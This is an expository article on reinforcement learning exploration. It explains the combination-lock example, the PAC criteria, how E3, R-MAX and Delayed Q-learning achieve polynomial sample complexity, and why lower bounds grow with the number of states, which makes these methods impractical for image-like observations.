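# Why Sample-Efficient Exploration Methods for Small State Spaces Do Not Scale to Images and Other Rich Observations

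## What is the exploration problem, and what would count as solving it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a game, steers a robot or holds a conversation, learns by acting. After each action, the environment changes and the agent sometimes receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best. It learns what an action does only by taking it, so it must sometimes try actions that look worse than the best one it knows, to find out whether they are. This is called exploration, and it is sample-efficient when it needs little experience.

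Since 1998, computer scientists have had algorithms that provably learn near-optimal behaviour from an amount of experience that grows only polynomially with the number of distinct situations the agent can perceive. An agent that perceives through a camera, a microphone or text almost never perceives exactly the same thing twice, and for such an agent the guarantee is useless. Explaining why requires a model of the environment and a definition of success.

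### States, actions and value

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of S states, a set of A actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward rule r(s, a), whose values lie between 0 and 1 by convention. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, so a state must contain everything about the past that still matters. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give navigation as the simplest example. The state is the agent's location, the actions are single steps north, south, east or west, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal. In their example of a conversational agent, the state can be the whole transcript so far, and few transcripts ever occur twice.

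In the episodic version of the model the agent acts for H steps, the horizon, and then starts afresh. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a state is the total reward it collects on average from there to the end of the episode. Write V⋆ₕ(s) for the highest value any policy can reach from state s at step h, and Q⋆ₕ(s, a) for the highest value after taking action a first. Richard Bellman observed that whatever follows the first decision of an optimal policy must itself be optimal for the state in which that decision leaves the agent. This yields the Bellman equation:

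Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′), with V⋆ₕ(s) = the largest Q⋆ₕ(s, a) over all actions a.

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the value after the last step is zero. Anyone who knows P and r can therefore plan by filling in a table of values from the last step back to the first. The exploration problem arises because the agent knows neither P nor r.

Much of the literature replaces episodes with an interaction that never ends, and multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The Bellman equation keeps its form, with γ in front of the sum. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the process continues after each step, so the process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this quantity the effective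 horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, but their contribution shrinks toward zero. A formula in Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* implies that all rewards after step 921 together add at most 0.01 to the value when γ = 0.99. Results for episodes mostly carry over to the discounted case with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H.

### The lock

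In a combination lock with 20 steps and 4 actions, one action at each step is right and takes the agent to the next step. The other three send it into a dead branch, where it stays until the episode ends. The right action at step 20 earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything. With two states per step, alive and dead, the lock has about 40 states and 160 state-action pairs. Someone who knew the lock could solve the Bellman equation by hand. The right action at step 20 is worth 1, so being alive at step 20 is worth 1, so the right action at step 19 is worth 1, and so on back to the start.

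An agent that picks its actions at random opens the lock with probability 4^-20, or about one in 10^12. At a thousand episodes per second, this would take about 35 years on average. The reward does not reflect partial progress, so an agent that gets the first nineteen actions right and the last one wrong receives the same reward as one that gets the first action wrong.

*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces constructions like this back at least to Koenig and Simmons in the early 1990s. The details vary. In Langford's version, a wrong action sends the agent back to the beginning of the chain. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) describes an experiment with a lock that also has 20 steps and 4 actions, but there two of the four actions keep the agent alive, so random play succeeds about once in a million episodes instead of once in a trillion.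 The chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so a small change in the fraction of actions that keep the agent alive can change the difficulty by a factor of a million.

The most common exploration rule is ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action that its current estimates rate highest, and with probability ε it takes a random one. (This ε is a probability, unrelated to the accuracy ε below.) On the lock the rule is useless. Until the first success every estimate is zero, so the "greedy" action is whatever the tie-breaking rule picks. If ties break at random, the chance of success is 4^-20 again. If the rule always favours one action, and that action is wrong at every step, the agent takes each right action with probability only ε/4. For ε = 0.1 the chance of getting all twenty right is then about 10^-32. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement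 Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) gives a consistent worst case, in which the number of episodes can grow like (A/ε)^H.

ε-greedy chooses actions using an estimate of their value, without tracking which actions it has tried or how uncertain the estimate is. An agent could instead record which actions it has taken in each state, and use each episode to follow a known route to a state-action pair it has never tried. This lock is deterministic and has only about 160 such pairs, so the agent would try them all within about 160 episodes. To reach the untried action at step 15, the agent must take fourteen correct actions in a row, even though none of them has ever produced a reward. In this sense, exploration must be planned, because random deviations from the best policy known so far are not enough.

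The lock is a worst case, and ε-greedy often does well on ordinary tasks. If the lock gave a small reward for each right action, ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 would open it in roughly two thousand episodes, provided that one success is enough to make an action the greedy one. Each right action would then become part of the greedy policy, and exploration would continue from there. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, took 155 benchmark tasks, added some randomness to each, and computed the value of every action on the assumption that the agent would act at random ever after. In more than half of the tasks, taking the action with the highest such value came within 5 per cent of the best possible return. In principle this rule also solves the lock, because the right first action is worth 4^-19 under random play and a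 wrong one is worth 0. But detecting a difference of 4^-19 takes trillions of episodes, so the measure of difficulty that Laidlaw and colleagues propose also includes the size of the gap. (They too call it an "effective horizon", though it is not 1/(1 − γ).) Random exploration therefore works where rewards or the dynamics help it along, but a guarantee for every MDP has to cover locks as well.

### Two definitions of success

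An algorithm that learns from random experience can always get an unrepresentative sample, and it can never determine probabilities exactly. Theorists therefore ask for results that are "probably approximately correct", or PAC, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within ε of optimal. Two common criteria for exploration are based on this idea, and they measure slightly different things.

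Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, measures exploration by counting mistakes. A time step is a mistake if the value of the algorithm's behavior from the current state onward, including the effects of later learning, is more than ε below that state's optimal value. The sample complexity of exploration is the total number of mistakes over the infinite run. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this total stays below a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). An efficient PAC-MDP algorithm must also keep its memory and its computation per step polynomial.

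The alternative criterion requires the algorithm to explore for a bounded number of episodes, stop, and return a policy that is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits this formulation to Fiechter (1994). *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) presents both criteria for episodic problems, where Kakade's count becomes the number of episodes in which the policy was more than ε below optimal.

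Under the counting criterion, the algorithm never has to declare that it has finished. Its mistakes may come late, and as Strehl and colleagues point out, there is no limit on how bad each one is. Under the output criterion, the algorithm may perform badly in every episode of its exploration phase without penalty, but it has to determine when to stop. The difference is greatest when the agent cannot restart. In a lock with no episodes and a permanent dead branch, the agent's first wrong action traps it in that branch. From then on its behaviour is optimal by Kakade's count, because every policy is worth zero in a dead state, so the agent has made few mistakes but learned nothing. Kakade acknowledges that his guarantee covers only the states the agent happens to visit and does not ensure a good policy from anywhere else. An agent that had to output a good policy for the start state would need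 some way to return there, and Fiechter's algorithm did rely on a reset action.

When episodes do restart, an algorithm that meets either criterion can be adapted to meet the other. An algorithm that outputs a good policy can keep playing it, so it makes at most as many mistakes as the number of episodes it spent exploring. Conversely, if an algorithm has at most N bad episodes, we can run it for 10N episodes, pick one at random, and output the policy it used in that episode. That policy is bad with probability at most one in ten.

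Algorithms that meet these criteria with polynomially many samples exist, and the best possible polynomial for episodic problems is well understood. Domingues and colleagues proved that, when the transitions may differ from step to step, any algorithm needs on the order of H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε² episodes in the worst case under either criterion. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, gave the first algorithm for the output criterion that matches this bound up to a constant factor, in some regimes. The bound grows in proportion to S, and no algorithm can avoid this dependence if the environment may be any MDP with S states.

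### What supervised learning does differently

Machine learning can handle large input spaces. In supervised learning, the learner receives examples, such as images with their correct labels, and must predict the labels of new images from the same source. Without further assumptions, this too requires a number of examples that grows with the number of possible images. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, explain that the field avoids this by having the learner choose in advance a function class F, a set of candidate predictors such as all the functions a certain neural network can compute. The assumption that F contains the correct predictor is called realizability.

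The gain is easiest to see for labels without noise. Take a candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of images. The probability that it nevertheless gets n random examples right is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). There are |F| candidates, so the probability that any bad one survives is at most |F|·e^(−εn). To push this below δ it is enough that

n ≥ (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

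With a million candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 337 examples. With a million million candidates it is 613. These figures don't depend on the number of possible images, so they are the same for pictures of any size, even though a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels already has about 10^30 versions. Foster and Rakhlin give the general form for numerical predictions: with T examples and realizability, the average squared error is of order log |F| / T. For an infinite class, such as a network with real-valued weights, other measures of capacity replace log |F|. Even without realizability, when no candidate is correct, the learner still ends up close to the best candidate in the class, though for some kinds of error it needs more examples.

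In 2003, Kakade compared the number of states S in reinforcement learning to the number of possible inputs in supervised learning. Most supervised learning guarantees do not depend on the number of inputs, but many reinforcement learning algorithms need experience polynomial in S. He also noted that Kearns, Mansour and Ng had already found methods that need an amount of experience independent of S but exponential in the horizon. This is little help on the lock, because trying all 4^20 combinations also takes a number of attempts that does not depend on S. Ideally, the experience needed would be polynomial in H, A and log |F| and would not depend on S.

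Giving the agent a function class that generalises is not enough. The argument above needs the training examples to come from the same source as the cases on which the predictor must later perform, and an exploring agent produces its own examples. Suppose the agent plays the lock at random and we fit a predictor of value to the results. The predictor may generalise flawlessly to further episodes of random play. But only about one such episode in a million can still reach the reward after ten steps, so the training data will contain almost nothing from the second half of the lock, where the reward is.

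## How do E3, R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning explore a small state space?

An agent that records what it has tried can plan a route to wherever it has little data. E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh presented in 1998, was the first algorithm that provably does this in a general MDP within a polynomial number of steps, without the reset action that Fiechter relied on. Their 2002 paper, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the full account. R-MAX (2002) and Delayed Q-learning (2006) are simpler descendants. All three methods are tabular, meaning they keep separate statistics for every state and action and share nothing between states.

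### Known states and two plans

E3 keeps a record for every action in every state the agent has visited: how often the agent took the action, what reward it received, and which states came next. The observed frequencies serve as an estimate of the transition rule. In a state with little data, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. Once the agent has taken every action in a state m times, the state counts as known, meaning that its estimated transitions and rewards are accurate enough to plan with. The threshold is

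m = O((S·H·G/ε)⁴ · Var · log(1/δ)).

Here G is the largest return the agent could collect in H steps, Var is an upper bound on the variance of the rewards, and the O hides a constant. In the discounted setting, H is 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithm, the number of steps after which all remaining rewards add at most ε to the value. When the goal is a high average reward per step, the guarantee compares E3 only with policies that come close to their long-run average within H steps. Some policies take longer, for instance because they must first reach a remote state with high rewards.

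Whenever the agent reaches a known state, it builds a known-state model, which contains the known states with their estimated transitions and rewards, plus one extra state that stands for everything else. Any transition out of the known states leads to the extra state, which gives no reward and has no exit. The agent then solves the Bellman equation for this model twice. The exploitation plan maximises reward in the model. The escape plan replaces the model's rewards with a reward only for being in the extra state, so it finds a fast and likely way out of the known states. If the exploitation plan comes within ε/2 of the optimal value, the agent follows it or, in the discounted setting, stops and outputs it. Otherwise, the agent follows the escape plan for up to H steps and resumes balanced wandering once it reaches an unknown state.

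Suppose that in the lock the agent knows the dead branch and the first five live states, and has never been further. Every reward it has seen is 0, so the exploitation plan is worth 0. In the known-state model, the right action at step 5 leads to the extra state, so the escape plan is to take the five right actions in a row. Kearns and Singh contrast E3 with ε-greedy, noting that an E3 agent explores by carrying out a plan of many steps whose chance of success it has already computed.

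The proof first assumes that the agent knows the optimal value in advance and can use it to choose between the plans. It then removes this assumption by having the agent compute the escape plan first and look up its probability of success in the model. If this probability is above ε/(2G), the agent explores. Otherwise it exploits, because the exploitation plan must then be nearly optimal, as the next part explains. The drawback is that the agent explores everything it can reach in reasonable time before it tries to earn any reward. Kearns and Singh also sketch a variant that explores with probability 1/t at time t and otherwise exploits, which may earn much more along the way.

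### Why E3 works, and where the number of states comes in

Planning in an estimated model is only useful if a policy's value in the model is close to its value in the environment. The simulation lemma guarantees that if every estimated probability and reward is within α of the truth, with α of order (ε/(S·H·G))², then every policy's H-step value in the model is within ε of its true value.

The proof separates rare transitions, those with probability at most β, from common ones. A state has up to S possible next states, so its rare transitions together have probability at most βS, and a walk of H steps includes one with probability at most βSH. A walk's return is at most G, so these walks contribute at most βSHG to the true value and at most (α + β)SHG to the value in the model. On all other walks, every transition has probability above β, so an error of α in that probability is a relative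 error of at most α/β. Over H steps this grows to about Hα/β, which changes the value by about GHα/β. With β = √α, both errors are at most of order √α·SHG, which is below ε when α is of the order stated.

The number of states first appears here because an action might lead to any of S next states. Estimating a probability to within α takes on the order of 1/α² trials, which produces the fourth power in the threshold.

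By the explore-or-exploit lemma, either some policy that stays among the known states is within α of optimal, or some policy leaves them with probability at least α/G. By the simulation lemma, the agent can find such a policy in its estimated model. The proof of the explore-or-exploit lemma starts with the optimal policy of the real environment and divides the H-step paths it can follow into those that stay among the known states and those that leave. Each staying path has the same probability and reward in an exact known-state model as in the environment, so together these paths contribute no more than the policy's value in that model. If that value is more than α below the optimum, the leaving paths must contribute at least α. No path is worth more than G, so the policy leaves the known states with probability at least α/G. This proof does not use the number of states.

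The proof uses the pigeonhole principle to show that the agent can't go on escaping forever. Balanced wandering in one state lasts at most A·m steps, because after that the state is known, so the total across all S states is at most S·A·m steps. Each escape attempt takes at most H steps and has a probability of at least ε/(2G) of producing at least one step of wandering. Up to logarithms, about (G/ε)·S·A·m attempts are therefore enough to make every state known. Once every state is known, there are no unknown states to escape to, so by the explore-or-exploit lemma the exploitation plan must be nearly optimal. Kearns and Singh emphasise that this is the worst case, and that E3 may find a good plan long before it knows the whole environment.

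They treat the number of actions as a constant, and their total for the discounted setting is O((S·H·G/ε)·log(S/δ)·m) steps. The threshold m already contains S⁴, so the total grows like S⁵. Four factors of S come from the accuracy the simulation lemma requires, and the fifth comes from the pigeonhole count. Over the following eight years, researchers removed the first four, apart from logarithms, but the fifth remains.

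### R-MAX: optimism instead of a choice

R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) removed the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting. The agent starts with a complete but made-up model, in which every action in every state leads to a fictitious state that gives the highest possible reward at every step forever. Once the agent has tried a state-action pair often enough, the pair counts as known, and the agent replaces its made-up entry with an estimated one. The agent always follows the optimal plan for its current model, and it replans after H steps or when another pair becomes known.

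This is optimism, which means treating anything uncertain as if it were as good as it could be. Untried actions look attractive, so the best plan in the model tends to lead to one. The agent follows a single plan without knowing in advance whether it will explore or exploit.

The proof resembles the explore-or-exploit lemma. The optimistic model gives at least as much reward as the environment everywhere, so the best plan's value in the model is at least the optimal value in the environment. The model and the environment differ only on paths that reach an unknown pair, and by at most G on each such path. Let p be the probability that the plan reaches an unknown pair. The plan's value in the environment is then at least the optimal value minus p·G. If p is below α/G, the plan is within α of optimal. Otherwise, the agent has a probability of at least α/G of reaching an unknown pair and learning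 something.

Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted the choice between exploring and exploiting to be implicit because they designed R-MAX for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An MDP is the special case where the opponent has only one action. In these games the agent cannot just decide to explore, because the opponent may be able to block its plan to leave the known entries. But if the opponent keeps the agent among known entries, the model is accurate there, and the agent earns the high value that the model predicted. Programmers had already used optimistic starting values for years, and an influential 1996 survey discussed them under the heading "Ad-Hoc Techniques", but R-MAX came with a proof that its use of optimism works.

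It also came with a better simulation lemma, for which estimates within ε/(S·H·G) of the truth are enough, without the square. The proof replaces the true transitions with the estimated ones, one step of the walk at a time. If the estimated probability of each of the S next states is off by at most α, each replacement changes the probabilities of all paths by at most α·S in total. After H replacements, the value has moved by at most H·S·α·G. The threshold in the paper is of order (S·H·G/ε)³, but the cube comes from a proof that is looser than necessary. The proof allows an estimate from m trials to be off by as much as m^(−1/3), although typical errors shrink like m^(−1/2). Using the same inequality directly would give a square.

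In his thesis, Kakade brought the dependence on the number of states and actions down to S²A. He also removed the condition that limited E3's average-reward guarantee to policies that come close to their long-run average within H steps. His guarantee instead measures the agent against the best possible H-step return, from the states it actually visits. The remaining improvement came from bounding the errors over the next states jointly. What matters for planning is the sum of the errors over all S next states, and this sum shrinks like √(S/m). A threshold proportional to S is therefore enough. In the analysis by Strehl and colleagues it is of order S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), up to logarithms. Multiply this by the S·A pairs that might have to become known, and by a further 1/(ε(1 − γ)²) for the time it takes to reach an unknown pair, and the result is their bound for R-MAX:

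S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) steps that are not near-optimal, up to logarithms.

S²A is also the number of entries in the table of transition probabilities, so the bound seems natural for an algorithm that estimates the whole table.

### Delayed Q-learning: values without a model

Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) showed in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that learning to act well does not take as much experience as learning the transition table, a question Kakade had left open. With a thousand states and four actions, the transition table has four million entries, while a table of Q-values, the estimated values of taking each action in each state, has four thousand. Their algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, stores only a few numbers per state-action pair and never estimates transition probabilities.

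Every Q-value starts at 1/(1 − γ), the largest value possible when rewards are at most 1. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value in its current state, and it never plans ahead or acts at random. Each time it takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r, lands in a state s′, and adds the number r + γ·(highest Q-value in s′) to a running sum for the pair. When the sum contains m such numbers, the algorithm considers a single update:

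- If the average of the m numbers is at least 2ε₁ below the current Q-value, the new Q-value is the average plus ε₁.
- If it isn't, the Q-value stays as it is.

In either case, the agent then starts collecting samples again from zero. Each update adds ε₁, a small number of order ε(1 − γ), which keeps the Q-values above the true optimal values with high probability, so the agent remains optimistic, as in R-MAX. Ordinary Q-learning changes its estimate after every step, while Delayed Q-learning waits in order to average out the noise.

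The algorithm also keeps the number of attempts finite. If an attempt fails and no Q-value in the table changed while the agent was collecting the samples, the algorithm stops collecting samples for that state-action pair until another Q-value changes. Repeating the test before then would very probably give the same result.

In Delayed Q-learning, every successful update lowers a Q-value by at least ε₁, and no Q-value can fall below zero, so each state-action pair undergoes at most 1/(ε₁(1 − γ)) successful updates. The greedy policy is nearly optimal if the current Q-values are optimistic, which they are, and nearly consistent with the Bellman equation in the states the agent is likely to visit. If they aren't nearly consistent there, the agent is likely to visit a pair whose Q-value is too high, and enough such visits produce an update. This is another explore-or-exploit argument, with overestimated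 pairs in place of unknown states.

The reason why S² drops to S lies in the sample size m. An accurate model has to give the right answer for any value function that planning might produce, so the error summed over all next states must be small. Delayed Q-learning only has to estimate one average, the expected reward plus discounted next value under the Q-values it currently holds. The number of samples this takes depends on the range of the numbers and the desired accuracy. It does not depend on how many different next states there are, except through a logarithm, which appears because the estimates for all pairs must hold at once. The resulting bound is

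SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) steps that are not near-optimal, up to logarithms.

Delayed Q-learning also needs much less memory and computation than a straightforward R-MAX. Its memory grows like S·A and its computation per step like log A, while R-MAX stores up to S²A numbers and has to solve its model again whenever enough new state-action pairs become known.

### Which of the two bounds is smaller?

Although Delayed Q-learning has the better dependence on S, it pays for this with worse powers of ε and 1 − γ. Dividing one bound by the other shows that the bound for Delayed Q-learning is smaller only when

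S > 1 / (ε(1 − γ)²).

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, Delayed Q-learning has a smaller bound than R-MAX only when there are more than 4,000 states, and with γ = 0.99 only when there are more than 100,000. Up to a constant, this threshold is the number of times that Delayed Q-learning may have to revise a single Q-value, and it discards its m samples after each attempt. R-MAX uses S times as many samples for a state-action pair as one such attempt, but it collects them only once. For an environment with 40 states and 4 actions, at ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the bounds are 4 × 10^14 steps for R-MAX and 4 × 10^16 for Delayed Q-learning, ignoring constants and logarithms.

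Building a model should help an agent explore, because planning can pass a discovery on to every state at once, whereas in Delayed Q-learning the information that a branch is worthless travels back one step per round of updates. The S² in R-MAX's bound comes from how the algorithm uses its data, and other ways of learning a model avoid it. *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2010) showed this with MoR-MAX, a modification of R-MAX that keeps collecting fresh samples for known state-action pairs in small batches and replaces an old estimate only if values have changed enough in the meantime. Each batch has to be accurate only for the value functions that occur during learning, of which there are polynomially many, whereas the original R-MAX proof had to cover every possible value function. The bound for MoR-MAX, SA/(ε²(1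 − γ)⁶) up to logarithms, is smaller than the bounds for both R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning.

R-MAX gives a state-action pair the maximum value until its m-th trial, when the pair's estimate takes effect all at once. Interval-estimation methods replace this threshold with a confidence interval around every estimate. They plan with the most favourable model inside the intervals, which narrow with each trial. Strehl and Littman (2005) proved that one such method, model-based interval estimation, also learns in polynomial time. It incorporates new experience faster and more smoothly than E3 or R-MAX, though its worst-case bounds are similar.

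### What the bounds give for the lock

If R-MAX plays the 20-step lock knowing that the environment is deterministic, one trial of each state-action pair is enough. At first every action looks equally good. A wrong action leads to the dead branch, where the untried actions look just as promising, so the agent tries some of those as well. Each trial replaces a fictitious entry in the agent's model with the true one. If the best plan in this model contains an untried pair, the agent is certain to reach one, because the model correctly predicts every transition before it. If the plan contains only known pairs, its true value equals its value in the model, and no other plan can have a higher value. Every episode that is not optimal therefore tries at least one new pair.

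There are about 160 state-action pairs, so R-MAX needs at most about 160 episodes, while random play needs about 10^12. In practice R-MAX needs fewer, because an early episode may try up to twenty new pairs. Once the agent has learned that every action in the dead branch is worthless, at most 60 more episodes can fail, one for each wrong action in a live state.

This agrees with Kakade's separate bound of S·A·H steps for deterministic environments. For the lock, that bound is 3,200 steps, or 160 episodes of 20 steps. The deterministic case was also the first to be analyzed. According to *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online timeline of these results, Koenig and Simmons published a tight analysis of it in 1993, five years before E3.

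For S = 40, H = 20, G = 1 and ε = 0.1, the general formula for E3's threshold, without the constant, the logarithm and the variance, gives 8,000⁴, or about 4 × 10^15, visits before a single state-action pair counts as known. I leave out the variance because the lock's reward has no noise, so including it would give m = 0, even though the agent still has to estimate transitions. The threshold is nearly four thousand times the number of episodes that random play needs on average to open the whole lock. At a thousand visits per second, reaching it would take about 130,000 years. For Delayed Q-learning with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the proof by Strehl and colleagues uses 1.7 billion samples for each attempted update and allows up to 12,000 successful updates of each Q-value.

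On these numbers, E3's advantage over random play appears only in longer locks. Lengthening the lock from 20 steps to 40 doubles both the number of states and the horizon, which raises E3's threshold by a factor of 256, to about 10^18. The expected wait under random play grows by a factor of a trillion, to about 10^24 episodes.

### Why the bounds are so loose

A threshold for E3 or R-MAX has to work in every environment with S states, including one where an action can lead to any of the 40 states with some small probability and the agent has to estimate each probability. In the lock, each action has exactly one outcome, so a single trial reveals it. Strehl and colleagues note that one factor of S disappears from the R-MAX bound if every action has at most a fixed number of possible next states, but the agent must know this limit beforehand. One trial can't show whether an environment is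 deterministic, and an agent that wrongly assumed it was might stop trying the best action in a state after one unlucky outcome.

The proofs also combine several worst cases that rarely occur together. The simulation lemma allows for a walk that crosses a rare transition to lose its entire value. The pigeonhole count then assumes that an escape attempt succeeds with probability only ε/(2G), which is 5 per cent for the lock, where the true probability is 100 per cent. It also assumes that the agent must get to know every state before it can exploit, and these factors multiply. Kearns and Singh write that they made "no serious attempt" to keep the bounds small, since they aimed to prove that a polynomial exists. Some of the slack remained two decades later, when *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gave a version of the lemma that is tight even in its constants. In this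 version, the error in the value grows less than proportionally with the error in the transition probabilities.

Prior knowledge can shrink the bounds too. R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning start from an upper estimate of each state-action pair's value, which has to be 1/(1 − γ) without prior knowledge. A designer who knows more can supply a lower estimate, as long as it never falls below the true value. If the estimate for an action is clearly below the optimal value of its state, the agent will almost certainly never try that action. The refined R-MAX bound of Strehl and colleagues does not count such pairs. Delayed Q-learning gains more, because its bound shrinks steadily as the starting estimates get closer to the optimal values of the states.

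In applications, people can set the threshold by hand. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that an implementation needs none of their other bounds. A threshold of five or ten trials may work well on a given problem, but the proof no longer covers it. Part of the difficulty also lies in the algorithm itself. Rao and Whiteson attribute the poor practical performance of R-MAX to its behavior before a pair becomes known, when its exploration within a state is effectively random and ignores the data already gathered there. In their view, interval estimation has weaker guarantees and needs careful tuning.

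A smaller threshold reduces the number of trials per pair but not the number of pairs. Even with one trial per pair, the agent may have to try every pair, because it learns nothing about one pair from trying another. The 160 episodes are few because the lock has only about 40 states.

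## Why can these methods not treat each image as a state?

An agent that sees through a camera could count every distinct image as a state and run R-MAX or Delayed Q-learning unchanged. Their guarantees would still hold, with S equal to the number of images, but they would be useless. A better algorithm would not help, because the growth with S is unavoidable in general. Strehl and colleagues proved that for any learning algorithm that meets two mild conditions, there is an MDP in which it acts more than ε below the optimum on at least the order of

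SA/ε² · ln(S/δ) steps.

### One slot machine per state

The proof uses an environment with S − 2 decision states and two outcome states. Each decision state has one safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5 + ε. The other actions are risky and give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, except that in some decision states one of them gives 1 with probability 0.5 + 2ε. After each reward, the agent moves to a random decision state. Each decision state is therefore a multi-armed bandit with A actions, and the agent has to find out whether one of the risky actions has a higher average reward than the safe one.

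With ε = 0.05, the agent has to distinguish a coin that lands heads 50 per cent of the time from one that does so 60 per cent of the time. This takes about a hundred tosses, because the share of heads in a hundred tosses typically strays about 5 percentage points from its true value. With ε = 0.005, the coins differ by only one percentage point, and the agent needs about ten thousand tosses. The number of tosses needed to test one lever therefore grows like 1/ε², and with A levers on each of about S machines the total is of order SA/ε². The logarithm appears because the guarantee covers all the machines together. To keep the probability of being wrong about at least one machine below δ, the agent must keep the probability of being wrong about each one to about δ/S.

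The designer of this environment chooses the good lever on each machine separately, so an agent may have found the best lever on 999 machines and still know nothing about the thousandth. Strehl and colleagues add in a footnote that an algorithm gains nothing by applying conclusions about one state to another, and can even do worse. If an agent decided after a hundred machines that the third lever is usually the good one, the designer could put the good lever elsewhere on all the others.

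The agent does not need to plan a route in this environment, because it reaches every machine by chance. It uses its samples to learn about each state separately.

### The powers of H change, the factor S does not

Strehl and colleagues left the horizon out of their bound to simplify the analysis. Later work included it, and published lower bounds now contain H², H³, H⁴ or no H. These bounds are consistent after accounting for differences in the quantity counted and the reward scale.

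Suppose that pulling a lever leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step of the episode, or to a bad state, which gives none. Reaching the good state is then worth about H, so a loss of ε in value corresponds to a difference of only about ε/H in probability, and testing each lever takes about (H/ε)² pulls. Dann and Brunskill (2015) used this construction in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* to show that an algorithm needs on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. Each episode starts at a random machine, so a policy's value is an average over all machines. The agent can therefore be wrong about some machines but cannot neglect a large share of them, and its best strategy is to spread its effort evenly.

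An episode has H steps, so the same bound in steps is SAH³/ε². In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) had already found the matching power in the discounted setting, where 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. Their bound is SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ) steps. Two of the three factors of 1/(1 − γ) come from the size of the payoff, as above. The third comes from a waiting state in front of the machine, where the agent spends about 1/(1 − γ) steps and its actions make no difference. If the agent is going to pull a bad lever when it reaches the machine, the value of its behaviour is already too low while it waits, so every step of waiting counts as a mistake. Lattimore and Hutter also drop the two conditions of Strehl and colleagues, that the agent's policy is deterministic and that it changes only in the state the agent has just visited.

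The bound on episodes from Domingues and colleagues contains H³ because they let the transition rule change from step to step. In their construction, the agent starts in a waiting state that it can leave at any of about H/3 moments, then walks down a tree of states to a leaf and chooses an action there. Only one combination of moment, leaf and action improves its odds, so the agent has on the order of HSA combinations to test instead of SA. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) had stated the same rate and pointed to a standard proof.

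The extra factor of H is a count of states, because when the rules change at every step, what the agent learns about a state at step 3 doesn't help it with the same state at step 4. The lock can be described either as 40 states with fixed rules, which gives SAH² = 40 · 4 · 20² = 64,000, or as two states, alive and dead, whose rules change at every step, which gives SAH³ = 2 · 4 · 20³ = 64,000.

Finally, some papers limit the total reward of an episode to 1, as in the lock, and this removes the H² that came from the size of the payoff. The lower bound for fixed transitions is then SA/ε² episodes. For some years nobody knew whether an algorithm could come close to it in long episodes. Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the cost must grow polynomially with H even with this scaling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than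 Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, refuted the conjecture with an algorithm whose cost grows only with the logarithm of H, though it also grows like S⁵A⁴. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, removed H altogether. Up to logarithms, their algorithm needs

SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε episodes.

The first term matches the lower bound, but the second is larger unless ε is tiny. With 40 states and 4 actions, the second term dominates until ε falls below about 4 × 10^-13.

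| Lower bound | Setting | Unit | Order, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strehl and colleagues | discounted, horizon left out | steps | SA/ε² |
| Lattimore and Hutter | discounted, fixed transitions | steps | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) |
| Dann and Brunskill | episodic, fixed transitions | episodes | SAH²/ε² |
| Domingues and colleagues | episodic, transitions change by step | episodes | SAH³/ε² |
| Zhou and colleagues | episodic, fixed transitions, total reward at most 1 | episodes | SA/ε² |

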